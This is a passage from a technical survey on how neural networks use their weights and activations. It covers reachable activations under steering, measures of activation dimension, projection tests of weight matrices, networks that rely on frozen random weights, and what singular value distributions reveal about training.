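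The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and an ordinary one as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with zero volume, so finding one setting of the parameters where the two activations differ is enough to show that they differ for almost all settings. Even if someone chooses the steering vector to force a match at one position, the activations at the next position almost surely differ.

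The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it only rules out exact equality between steered activations and those that prompts produce. There are at most countably many prompts, so they produce at most countably many of the uncountably many possible activation vectors. Even a steering vector of length $10^{-9}$ would almost surely yield an activation that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to ordinary ones.

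In their experiments with three models of up to about a billion parameters, an algorithm that tries every token at each position recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first token. The nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt, which suggests that steering had not moved the activations close to those of another prompt of the same length.

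Both theorems can hold because they allow different inputs. Neither implies that any weights are unused. A weight direction is unused only if the activations never vary along it, and activations can span the whole space even when many individual vectors are impossible. For example, the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the plane, and 4,096 linearly independent activation vectors span a stream of width 4,096.

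| Activations | Vectors that can occur | Unreachable directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from 768 to 3,072 numbers | A flat space of at most 768 dimensions | At least 2,304 |
| LayerNorm output, width 768, no zero gains | A curved surface within a flat space of 767 dimensions | 1 |
| RMSNorm output, width 768, no zero gains | An ellipsoid | None |
| ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs | A bent surface of at most 768 dimensions | Usually none |
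| Residual stream, any input vectors | All | None |
| Residual stream, text prompts | Isolated points | None if the points spread in every direction |

### How many dimensions activations use

Published estimates of the dimension of a language model's activations range from about 5 to more than 3,000, largely because researchers measure different things. Suppose that activations vary along 101 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along each of the others. Common measures then give:

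| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Dimensions spanned | 101 |
| Effective rank, from standard deviations | 89 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 81 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 4 |

Effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the total. The participation ratio is $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances, so a few large variances dominate it. Only the first row of the table gives direct evidence about whether a direction is unreachable.

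*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that these measures may disagree, and that any of them may change when the hidden coordinates change, even if the network still computes the same function. If the activations in the example feed directly into a weight matrix, dividing the activations along the first direction by 10 and multiplying the weights along it by 10 would leave the outputs the same but raise the participation ratio from 4 to 101.

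*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative measurements for the residual stream. It calculates effective rank from standard deviations, using 10 million activation vectors of each type. Effective rank was about 90 percent of the width for the residual stream and the outputs of fully connected blocks, and about 60 percent for attention outputs. The pattern held across several model families.

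In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream's standard deviation along all 4,096 principal directions was more than 1 percent of the largest, so no direction is unreachable at that layer. For the attention output, the standard deviation was below 1 percent of the largest along about a quarter of the directions. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the output matrix, which shrinks those directions, so they are rarely used but still reachable.

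Other work finds most of the variation in far fewer directions:

- *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) sets aside the small subspaces most closely tied to the next prediction. The rest of the stream spans thousands of dimensions, but its participation ratio is only 33 to 65. Two models of width 8,192 scored 36.0 and 42.5, while the highest values came from models of width 2,880.
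- *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 directions account for 40 to 90 percent of the stream's variation in six models with widths around 5,000.
- In Jha and Reagen's models, the participation ratio of the hidden layers was between 10 and 80, even in layers with 6,144 units. Widening a layer mostly added directions with little variance.

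These numbers are compatible with Wang and colleagues' 90 percent figure, since a few strong directions can account for most of the variance while thousands of weaker ones remain active.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are even lower. Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point among its neighbours on a possibly curved surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds values from 5 to 38 at widths up to 4,096. But we can't infer how many weight directions are unused from a low intrinsic dimension, because the activations can span more dimensions than that. For example, the bent line from the three ReLU neurons has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spans three dimensions.

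### Weak directions can still matter

A direction with little variance can still have a large effect, because later layers can amplify a weak signal. Wang and colleagues deleted all of an activation's directions, then restored them from strongest to weakest and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Recovering 99 percent of it took 39.1 percent of the directions for attention outputs, but 96.9 percent for the residual stream, or nearly 4,000 of its 4,096 directions.

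Further training can also make a model use directions it rarely used before. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) adapts a model by training extra vectors for its attention layers without changing its weights. In most heads of the final layer, fewer than half of the value vectors' dimensions account for 90 percent of the variance. About 80 percent of the trained vectors' squared length lies outside the directions that the original model mostly uses.

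A direction can affect a model's output even if recorded activations vary little along it. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) recorded activations from 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and found between 57 and 139 directions with variance above 0.01. They mistakenly described the remaining directions, which they put at 86 to 94 percent of the activation space, as having no effect on the output. These percentages match dividing the counts by 1,000. Dividing by the widths in the same table, 4,096 and 2,048, would give 93 to 99 percent.

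Either way, the sample was too small. If they recorded one vector per prompt, as in the rest of their setup, 200 vectors can vary along at most 199 directions. At least 95 percent of Llama's activation space would then look unused even if the model used all of it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements show that the supposedly empty directions affect the models' output. They added random vectors perpendicular to a steering vector. Almost all of the length of these random vectors would lie outside the 57 to 139 counted directions. Classifier ratings of the generated text for traits such as politeness mostly changed little. But the scores that the models give to possible next tokens shifted by 41 to 118 units in Qwen and 62 to 121 in Llama, compared with 44 to 206 for the steering vectors themselves. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether directions in which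 activations don't vary also have no effect.

### Testing a weight matrix by projection

A projection test measures how much of a weight matrix a network uses on given data. It removes the part of the matrix that acts only on directions missing from recorded activations and checks whether the outputs change.

1. Run the network on one data set and record the layer's input vectors $a_1, \dots, a_N$, with $N$ many times larger than the layer's width.
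2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix whose rows are these vectors. Keep the input directions with singular values above a chosen threshold as the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Replace the weight matrix $W$ with $W P$, where $P = V V^\top$ projects onto the kept directions.
4. Check that the outputs on the recorded data stay the same, up to rounding and the effect of the threshold.
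5. Compare the original and modified networks on a different data set.

If the kept directions span all the recorded activations $a_i$, then $P a_i = a_i$, and so $W P a_i = W a_i$. In the three-input example, the projection turns $(0.5, 0.2, -0.2)$ into $(0.2, -0.1, 0.1)$, the smallest-norm weights that give the same outputs. *KUDA* (2026), a method for removing knowledge from language models, uses the same algebra to change a layer's weights while preserving its outputs on data that the removal should not affect.

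The decomposition should include the mean $\mu$ of the activations. Subtracting the mean first would also count directions with a constant nonzero value as unused, and removing those changes the outputs unless $W(I - P)\mu$ is added to the layer's bias, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Subtracting the mean is right for finding directions that only act as a bias, such as the one LayerNorm leaves constant.

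The threshold introduces an error that is easy to calculate. If $v_k$ are the discarded directions and $s_k$ the mean squared activations along them, the mean squared change in the layer's sums is

$$\sum_k s_k\, \lVert W v_k \rVert^2.$$

A weak direction can therefore matter if the matrix amplifies it strongly. Later layers can amplify the change further, so the test has to compare both the layer's outputs and the network's final outputs.

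An unchanged result in step 4 is weak evidence, because the outputs cannot change when $P$ keeps the whole span of the recorded vectors. With 200 recorded vectors in a layer of width 4,096, the projection could remove at least 95 percent of the input directions and still give the same outputs on all 200. Only step 5 can reveal that other inputs use some of the removed directions. *Zero-Direction Probing* (2025) defines unused directions separately for each domain of text because, as with apparently dead neurons, inactivity on one kind of text does not guarantee inactivity on another. The second data set should therefore contain other languages, code and unusual formatting, as well as more text of the first kind.

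If the outputs change on the second data set, the removed directions were rarely used or missing from the first sample. If the outputs stay the same, the directions may be unreachable, but proving this requires showing that the earlier layers cannot produce them. For LayerNorm, the gains alone determine the unreachable direction, so finding it requires no data.

The test also doesn't show where the removed weights came from. They could be initial values, noise from training, side effects of Adam's rescaling, or something the network learned but no longer uses. To measure how much of the removed part is leftover initialization, one could apply $I - P$ to both the trained matrix and the saved initial one, then calculate the coefficient $r$ for the two results.

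## Random weights that a trained network depends on

The part of a weight matrix that remains after a projection test acts on directions that the activations use, but training may not have shaped it. Some trained networks depend on weights that still have their random starting values, and replacing those values with other random ones lowers accuracy to chance level.

### Random features

Take a network with one hidden layer whose weights never change, and train only the output weights $c_j$, known as the readout:

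$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\, \phi(w_j \cdot x).$$

The $w_j$ are fixed random vectors and $\phi$ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each $\phi(w_j \cdot x)$ is a *random feature* of the input. The output is linear in the $c_j$, so training the readout with squared error is ordinary linear regression.

Such a network can fit many functions because it can approximate an average over random vectors. Suppose that the target is

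$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\,\alpha(w)\, \phi(w \cdot x)\,\big],$$

where $w$ has the same distribution as the $w_j$ and $\alpha$ is some weighting. Choosing $c_j = \alpha(w_j)/m$ makes $f$ an average over $m$ random samples, so its typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. A hundred times as many neurons make the error about ten times smaller. But if $\alpha$ has to be huge for a few vectors that rarely come up, the layer may have to be impractically wide.

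Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trace the idea of learning from random features to the perceptron of the early 1960s, which learned a linear combination of random inner products. They report that Rahimi and Recht showed in 2009 that combinations of random features perform nearly as well as support vector machines and AdaBoost, which were then standard classifiers.

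### Random projections

A random layer also keeps most of the information in its input. Let $P$ be a matrix with $k$ rows whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance $1/k$. On average, $\lVert Px - Py \rVert^2$ equals $\lVert x - y \rVert^2$. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, if $k$ is large enough, then all pairs among $N$ points satisfy

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\lVert x - y \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Px - Py \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1 + \varepsilon)\,\lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

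with a probability of at least $1 - N^2 e^{-k(\varepsilon^2/4 - \varepsilon^3/6)}$. For a million points and 4,000 rows, the probability that any squared distance changes by more than 20 percent is below 0.1 percent. The number of input dimensions does not appear in the formula.

Wójcik used this property to train deep networks on data with millions of features by putting a random projection in front of the first trained layer. The networks were competitive with the best existing methods, but the best results came from a version that also trained the projection.

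### Why a fresh draw breaks the network

Every draw of $P$ preserves distances about equally well, but the trained weights after it multiply individual coordinates, and those differ from one draw to the next. Suppose that a fixed linear layer happens to have the rows $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$, and that the network should output its first input, $x_1$. Training finds the readout $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$:

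$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the second matrix replaces the first, the same readout gives only $x_2$. Even swapping the two rows of the original matrix, which keeps the same numbers, changes the output to $x_1 + x_2$.

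Wide layers have the same problem. If the entries of a fresh draw are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected output of a ReLU network with the old readout is

$$\frac{\sigma \lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_j c_j.$$

This depends on the input's length but not its direction, so it is the same number for all images of equal length. The actual output varies around this number in a way unrelated to the task.

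Fitting a new readout to the new draw repairs the damage. With regularized least squares, the predictions depend on the features only through the kernel

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(w_j \cdot x)\, \phi(w_j \cdot x'),$$

which approaches the same function for every draw as the layer gets wider. Two wide random layers therefore lead to almost the same predictions if each has its own readout, while exchanging the readouts ruins both. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) writes a one-layer transformer in this form, with everything frozen except the output head, and derives a limit for the attention part of its kernel.

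### Selecting and rescaling random weights

Later experiments trained something other than a final readout. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* gives each frozen weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ a score $s_{uv}$ and runs the network with only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, for instance the top 30 percent. Training changes the scores:

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\, w_{uv}\, h_u,$$

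where $h_u$ is the output of neuron $u$ and $z_v$ is the sum that neuron $v$ receives. A score rises when the connection would push $z_v$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Discarded connections receive updates too, so they can return.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and reached 73.3 percent accuracy. This equals the accuracy of ResNet-34, a network with 21.8 million weights, trained in the usual way. The subnetwork reached this accuracy only when all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in their random signs. With normally distributed weights, it reached 67.95 percent. The larger network that contains the subnetwork reaches 78.1 percent when all its weights are trained.

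The selection of connections contains a lot of learned information. Describing which 30 percent of 69 million connections were selected can take about 60 million bits, and the selection works only with the random weights it was trained on. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) add in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* that the experiments show that good subnetworks exist, but not how common they are. A gradient-based search may find one that random sampling would almost never find.

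Batch normalization rescales each feature, then multiplies it by a gain and adds a bias. Frankle and colleagues trained only these gains and biases and left all other weights at their random values. In a 110-layer classifier, they trained about 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters. The network reached 69.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3 percent when everything was trainable and 10 percent for guessing. An 866-layer network trained the same way reached 82 percent. On ImageNet, the correct category was among a 200-layer network's five best guesses 32 percent of the time.

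Training the same number of randomly chosen weights instead of the gains and biases gave accuracy 17 to 21 points lower on CIFAR-10 and never above 4 percent on ImageNet. Gains and biases are more useful because each one acts on a whole feature. In the 110-layer network, 27 percent of the gains ended up below 0.01 in magnitude. Setting these gains to zero did not change the accuracy, so training had in effect switched off more than a quarter of the random features and adapted the rest.

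### Transformers with random weights inside

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the attention and fully connected blocks at their random initial values and trained only the input and output embeddings. Two-layer models of width 1,024 reached a median accuracy of 100 percent over ten random starts on each of four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and retrieving a value that appeared earlier in the sequence. At width 16, the random model scored 1.3 percent on modular addition, compared with 97.2 percent for a fully trained model.

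When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output embeddings, the model got 47.9 percent of its training examples in modular addition right but only 0.4 percent of new ones. The input embeddings have to be trained too, so that they place the activations in a subspace where the random blocks already do something useful. In the modular addition model, ten directions accounted for 73 percent of the variance of the embeddings. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3 percent, so the computation wasn't confined to a few neurons.

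The random model did badly on tasks that need many dimensions. On a test of memorizing arbitrary associations, it got 4.5 percent right, while a fully trained model got 80.5 percent. A random model of width 512 trained on simple children's stories wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. Its loss was 2.64, about the same as that of a fully trained model of width 32 with a fourteenth as many trained parameters.

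Newer work freezes one type of component at a time. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of a Llama-style model. One froze the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, at their random values. Another froze the fully connected blocks, and a third replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions, the same for every input.

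| What stays random | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia text | Loss on educational web text | Associations memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% |
| Query and key matrices | 97% | 3.07 | 3.16 | 69% |
| Fully connected blocks | 100% | not reported | not reported | 19% |
| The attention pattern itself | 11% | 3.73 | 4.08 | 67% |

Random query and key matrices work as well as they do because the vectors they multiply can still learn. Leaving out the encoding of position, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

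$$h_i^\top B\, h_j, \qquad B = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activation vectors there. If the trained parts of the network learn to produce an $h_i$ that points along $B h_j$, position $i$ will attend strongly to position $j$. Dong and colleagues found that such models form induction heads, a well-known circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. They also prove that one layer with random queries and keys and enough heads can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions, as long as the inputs stay in a bounded region.

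The fixed random mixture cannot form induction heads, because the positions it attends to do not depend on the tokens. It still reached 100 percent accuracy on ten-digit addition and classified restaurant and business reviews slightly better than the fully trained model.

Random queries and keys make language modelling appreciably worse. A loss difference of 0.11 means that the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, is 12 percent higher, and a difference of 0.29 means 34 percent. In the memorization test, the models with frozen parts did worse partly because they had fewer trainable parameters, but they also stored less in each one. The fully trained model stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.25 for the model with random queries and keys and 1.13 for the one with random fully connected blocks.

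Depth is another obstacle. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings, as Zhong and Andreas had, accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100 percent with two layers to 24 percent with eight. The activations of different tokens became more alike in deeper random models, which makes them harder for the output embeddings to distinguish. Random layers also performed worse than pretrained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a large Google model, with six random layers of the same width. On an addition task, the random layers levelled off at a loss of about 0.38, against 0.21 for the pretrained ones. On another task, their training loss stayed at the level of coin-flipping for 50,000 steps.

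Random weights also occur in some fine-tuned models. Low-rank adaptation keeps a trained matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product $BA$, where $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers and $B$ maps those to the output. Developers can freeze one factor at random values to save memory. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) found that at rank 2, freezing $A$ gave results 11 points better than freezing $B$ on one task that tests output format. The advantage is limited to low ranks. At rank 2, an adapter with $A$ frozen responds to only two random directions of its input but can learn what to add to the output for each, while an adapter with $B$ frozen can change the output only along two random directions.

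### Removing singular values from random layers

If later layers depend on the details of a random matrix, removing part of that matrix should do more damage than removing part of a trained one. Staats and colleagues tested this on small CIFAR-10 classifiers with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They trained one network normally and another with its final scores multiplied by 15, which put it in the lazy regime, where the weights stay near their starting values. The normal network reached 53 percent accuracy and the lazy one 44 percent. Setting the smallest 20 percent of the singular values in the three hidden layers to zero hardly changed the normal network's accuracy but lowered the lazy network's considerably.

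Staats and colleagues also compared a fully trained network with one whose first two layers were frozen at their random values. The fully trained network reached 53.5 percent accuracy, and the one with frozen layers reached 46 percent. They then removed singular values that made up 80 percent of the total in each of those two layers. Accuracy fell to chance in the network with frozen layers, but only to 50 percent in the fully trained one.

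The frozen layers are the clearer case because training never changed them. Their singular values resemble those of any random matrix, yet the network cannot work without these layers. In the lazy network, the learned part of the scores is small compared with the rest, so the same disturbance can more easily outweigh it.

How many directions the 80 percent covers depends on how the singular values are distributed. A random 512 by 512 matrix has no dominant directions. If the removal started with the smallest values, about 50 of the 512 directions would remain, and those 50 would have no special relevance to the images. Training concentrates what the network needs in the strongest directions, so the same procedure leaves it intact. Staats and colleagues did not retrain the later layers after the removal, and a new readout might recover much of the accuracy from 50 random directions. The result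 is therefore evidence that the later layers had adapted to this particular matrix, but it doesn't show that the task needs the whole matrix. Staats and colleagues also don't state how many random starts they used.

### Resetting and redrawing a layer

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) introduced two tests that help separate these possibilities. The *reset* test returns one layer of a trained network to its initial weights. The *redraw* test gives that layer new random weights from the same distribution. Both tests leave the other layers' trained weights in place and measure accuracy without any retraining.

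Zhang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, then changed the weights of one layer at a time. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Returning the first layer to its initial weights also greatly reduced accuracy, but doing this to any one of the other layers made almost no difference. Those layers work with the random weights they started from, but not with new ones drawn from the same distribution.

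| Reset | Redraw | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | The layer's original random weights are sufficient, and the other layers have adapted to them |
| Harmless | Harmless | The layer contributes little, or only something that any draw provides |
| Harmful | Harmful | The network needs something that training changed in this layer |

Many blocks in residual networks fit the second row. Most of the signal can bypass a block through its residual connection, so it matters little which random weights the block contains. Whether random blocks help depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues froze most of the blocks in several residual classifiers from the start of training and compared these networks with ones that lacked those blocks. On CIFAR-10, the two were usually about equally good. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network had an error of 36.0 percent with the frozen blocks and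 41.5 percent without them. But a 50-layer network had an error of 44.4 percent with the frozen blocks and did better without them.

A harmful redraw combined with a harmless reset points to random weights that the network depends on. The harmful redraw isn't enough by itself, because redrawing a fully learned layer is harmful too. A harmless reset also doesn't show that training left the layer unchanged. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the reset test to agents that learn by trial and error, notes that the later layers in Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers often moved far from their initial values and still tolerated a reset. Resets that are harmless one layer at a time can also do harm when combined. In a deeper MNIST network, resetting all the layers after the first did serious damage, while resetting alternate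 layers was mostly harmless.

Weight decay complicates the reset test. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, though they found similar patterns in image classifiers trained with it. In a language model where weight decay has shrunk the initial weights to 1.6 percent of their original size, a reset restores them at about 60 times their remaining size. Unless a normalization step follows the layer, the reset could fail just because the restored weights are far too large.

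A harmful reset also doesn't mean that the random part of the layer is useless. Training may have added a few strong directions that the network needs while it continues to use the random matrix underneath. To test this, one can use the coefficient $r$ to change only the residue:

$$W_T - r W_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_T - r W_0 + r W_0',$$

where $W_0'$ is a fresh draw. The first matrix lacks the residue, and the second has an equally large random part that the other layers have never encountered. If removing the residue harms the outputs, the network was using it. If only the replacement does harm, the network had learned to tolerate its own residue without needing it. Since $r$ is an average over directions, neither matrix separates the initial weights perfectly.

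### Mechanism or noise

One reason to include random weights like these in an explanation of a network is that they take part in the computation. Zhong and Andreas describe the random transformer as already able to perform the task on some subspace, so that training only has to find the right encoding of inputs and outputs. In their model for modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers lie on circles, and the measurements are consistent with an algorithm known from fully trained models, which treats numbers as angles and adds them. The steps between the circle and the answer all happen in random weights. An explanation that left those weights out could not predict the network's answers or the effect of changing the weights.

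The opposite view is that the random weights are fixed noise and only the learned parts around them are worth explaining. Frankle and colleagues point out that one could store their networks as the gains, the biases and the random seed that generates all the other weights. The seed contains no information about images. Other random draws gave similar accuracy once training had adapted the gains and biases to them, so the only explanation for a particular random weight being 0.013 is that the random number generator produced that value. On this view, it is enough to note that the layer supplies many varied features and to explain how the learned weights combine them.

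The fact that other random draws would work as well does not prove that the particular values need no explanation. Training a full network from a different seed also produces different weights, often with similar accuracy, and nobody concludes that the learned weights need no explanation. A better argument is that the random values are independent of the data. This holds for frozen layers, but less well for selected subnetworks. Each weight in a subnetwork still has its random value, but it was kept because that value was useful, so the pattern of kept weights reflects the task.

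Whether the exact values of frozen random weights matter also depends on the purpose. Someone studying what a network learned can treat a frozen layer as noise with known statistics, but predicting how the network responds to a given input, or editing it safely, requires the actual values. Even then, most of their detail may not matter. If the activations reaching a 1,024-wide matrix varied along only ten directions, ten columns of numbers, about 1 percent as many as the matrix contains, would describe everything the matrix does to that variation.

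Finding those columns requires the activations. Zhong and Andreas conclude that trying to understand models by inspecting their parameter matrices, without studying their behaviour on natural data, may be fundamentally limited. This limit applies to the inner layers of their models, because the frozen matrices there are the same before and after training, whichever of the four tasks the model has learned.

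## What the singular values of a weight matrix can and cannot show

Many researchers study weight matrices without running the network, and they often start with the singular values. Large matrices of independent random numbers all have nearly the same distribution of singular values, so a trained matrix with a different distribution must contain something other than independent random numbers. But a distribution that looks random does not show that training left the weights unchanged, or that the network can work without them.

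### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N \ge M$, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 how such a matrix behaves as it grows. In terms of singular values $\nu$, their law has the density

$$P(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}}{\pi \sigma^2 M\, \nu}, \qquad \nu_\pm = \sigma\,(\sqrt{N} \pm \sqrt{M}),$$

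and no singular values lie outside the edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$. For a square matrix with entry variance $1/N$, the edges are 0 and 2, and the density is a quarter circle, $\sqrt{4 - \nu^2}/\pi$. A 3,072 by 768 matrix whose entries have standard deviation 0.02 has edges at 0.55 and 1.66, so none of its singular values are close to zero. Only the variance of the entries matters, so uniform and normal entries give the same curve.

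The range between the edges is called the bulk, and singular values outside it are outliers. Researchers usually interpret the bulk as random and the outliers as learned.

### Image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues applied this reading to image classifiers. They trained a network with three layers of 512 neurons until it classified every training image correctly, then examined the second layer's weight matrix. Most of its singular values still followed a curve close to the initial one, and a few were larger than any in a random matrix. The exact law no longer fitted, so they used a modified form with one extra adjustable parameter for the curve.

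They also tested the gaps between neighbouring singular values. If the values are rescaled so that the average gap is 1, the gaps $s$ in a random matrix closely follow a formula known as the Wigner surmise:

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\, e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Under the Wigner surmise, only 0.8 percent of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 9.5 percent for values placed independently of one another. The test did not reject the surmise for any layer examined, including the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19, two large classifiers trained on ImageNet. The entries of most singular vectors also looked like random numbers. The main exceptions were the vectors with the largest singular values.

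Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of each matrix contains no relevant information. But they also describe a case where this reasoning fails. If a network learns to copy another network whose weights are random, its own weights will match the predictions for random matrices, even though it learned every weight.

Singular values also contain no information about directions. Rotating the outputs of a matrix changes what it computes but not its singular values:

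$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original matrix and the rotated one both have singular values 2 and 1. If training had turned one into the other, the residue coefficient $r$ would be 0, but the singular values would be the same as at initialization.

### Power-law tails

In some large networks, the singular values have no clear boundary between bulk and outliers. Martin and Mahoney described these distributions as heavy-tailed, meaning the density of the squared singular values $\lambda$ falls off slowly, as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$, for example, doubling $\lambda$ leaves a quarter as many values above it. In later work with Peng, they used the fitted exponent to judge the quality of trained networks without test data.

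Thamm and colleagues tested whether such a power law describes the tail. They examined eight weight matrices from four image classifiers and rejected the power law for five. For a sixth, a layer of VGG19, a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better. In that layer, the estimated exponent of the cumulative distribution also rose from about 1 to about 2 towards the largest values, so a fitted exponent would depend on which part of the tail the fit used. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, ran the same kind of test on the fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 and also rejected the power law.

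These tests show that the exponent often isn't a real property of the matrix, but they don't settle whether it is useful for ranking networks. Even an exponent that fits badly may correlate with accuracy, since it roughly measures how far training has spread out the singular values. The exponent doesn't measure how much of the initial matrix is left, because the tail consists of the largest singular values, which training changes most.

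### Learned patterns hidden in the bulk

Training can add a pattern to a random matrix without producing an outlier. Suppose that the matrix is

$$W = W_0 + t\, u v^\top,$$

where $W_0$ is a large square random matrix with entry variance $1/N$, $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors unrelated to it, and $t$ is the strength of the pattern. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that the pattern produces an outlier only if $t$ exceeds 1. The outlier then appears at

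$$t + \frac{1}{t},$$

and the squared overlap between its singular vectors and the true $u$ and $v$ is $1 - 1/t^2$. Multiplying these results together shows how much of the pattern the outlier's rank-one part contains, which is a fraction $1 - 1/t^4$.

| Pattern strength $t$ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Share of the pattern in the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 52% |
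| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 99.6% |

The threshold exists because a random matrix stretches some directions much more than others. At $t = 1$, the pattern sends $v$ to a vector of length 1, and the random part adds a nearly perpendicular vector of about the same length. Their sum has length about 1.41, while the random matrix alone stretches its strongest directions by a factor of almost 2.

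The formulas are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but they work well at modest sizes. When Nishikawa and colleagues added patterns of strength 3 and 2 to random 100 by 200 matrices, the squared overlaps averaged 0.940 and 0.859, compared with predictions of 0.939 and 0.860.

A network can easily use a pattern that is too weak to produce an outlier. For example, if $t = 0.8$ in a matrix of width 4,096, the activations often point along $v$, and the next layer responds to $u$, then the pattern contributes 0.8 to that response. The random part typically contributes 50 times less, $1/\sqrt{4096}$ or about 0.016. The singular values don't show the pattern because they don't depend on which directions the network uses. A hundred such patterns would add only 1.6 percent to the squared norm of the matrix.

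An experiment by Thamm and colleagues shows that a layer can learn something useful while its weight matrix still looks random. They trained a network in the lazy regime, and the singular values and singular vectors of its second-layer matrix passed every test for randomness. Yet when they returned this matrix to its initial values, the network's accuracy fell from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. The learned part did show up when they subtracted the initial matrix from the trained one and analysed the difference.

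For a general matrix of independent entries, the threshold is $\sigma (NM)^{1/4}$, which is proportional to the size of the random part. If weight decay shrinks the random part to 39 percent of its initial size, patterns stronger than 0.39 can produce outliers.

The theorem also assumes that the pattern is unrelated to the random matrix, which may not hold for patterns that develop from the initial weights. If training adds 0.5 to the initial matrix's largest singular value, that value rises from 2 to 2.5, but an unrelated pattern would need a strength of 2 to produce the same value. An outlier's size is therefore an unreliable measure of how much training changed the matrix.

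Some networks start from random orthogonal matrices, which do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law because all their singular values are 1. For these, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that a pattern of any strength moves one singular value up and another down, to

$$\frac{\sqrt{t^2 + 4} + t}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{t^2 + 4} - t}{2}.$$

With $t = 0.5$, these are 1.28 and 0.78. A single learned pattern can therefore produce both an unusually large singular value and an unusually small one.

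### Randomness that comes from training

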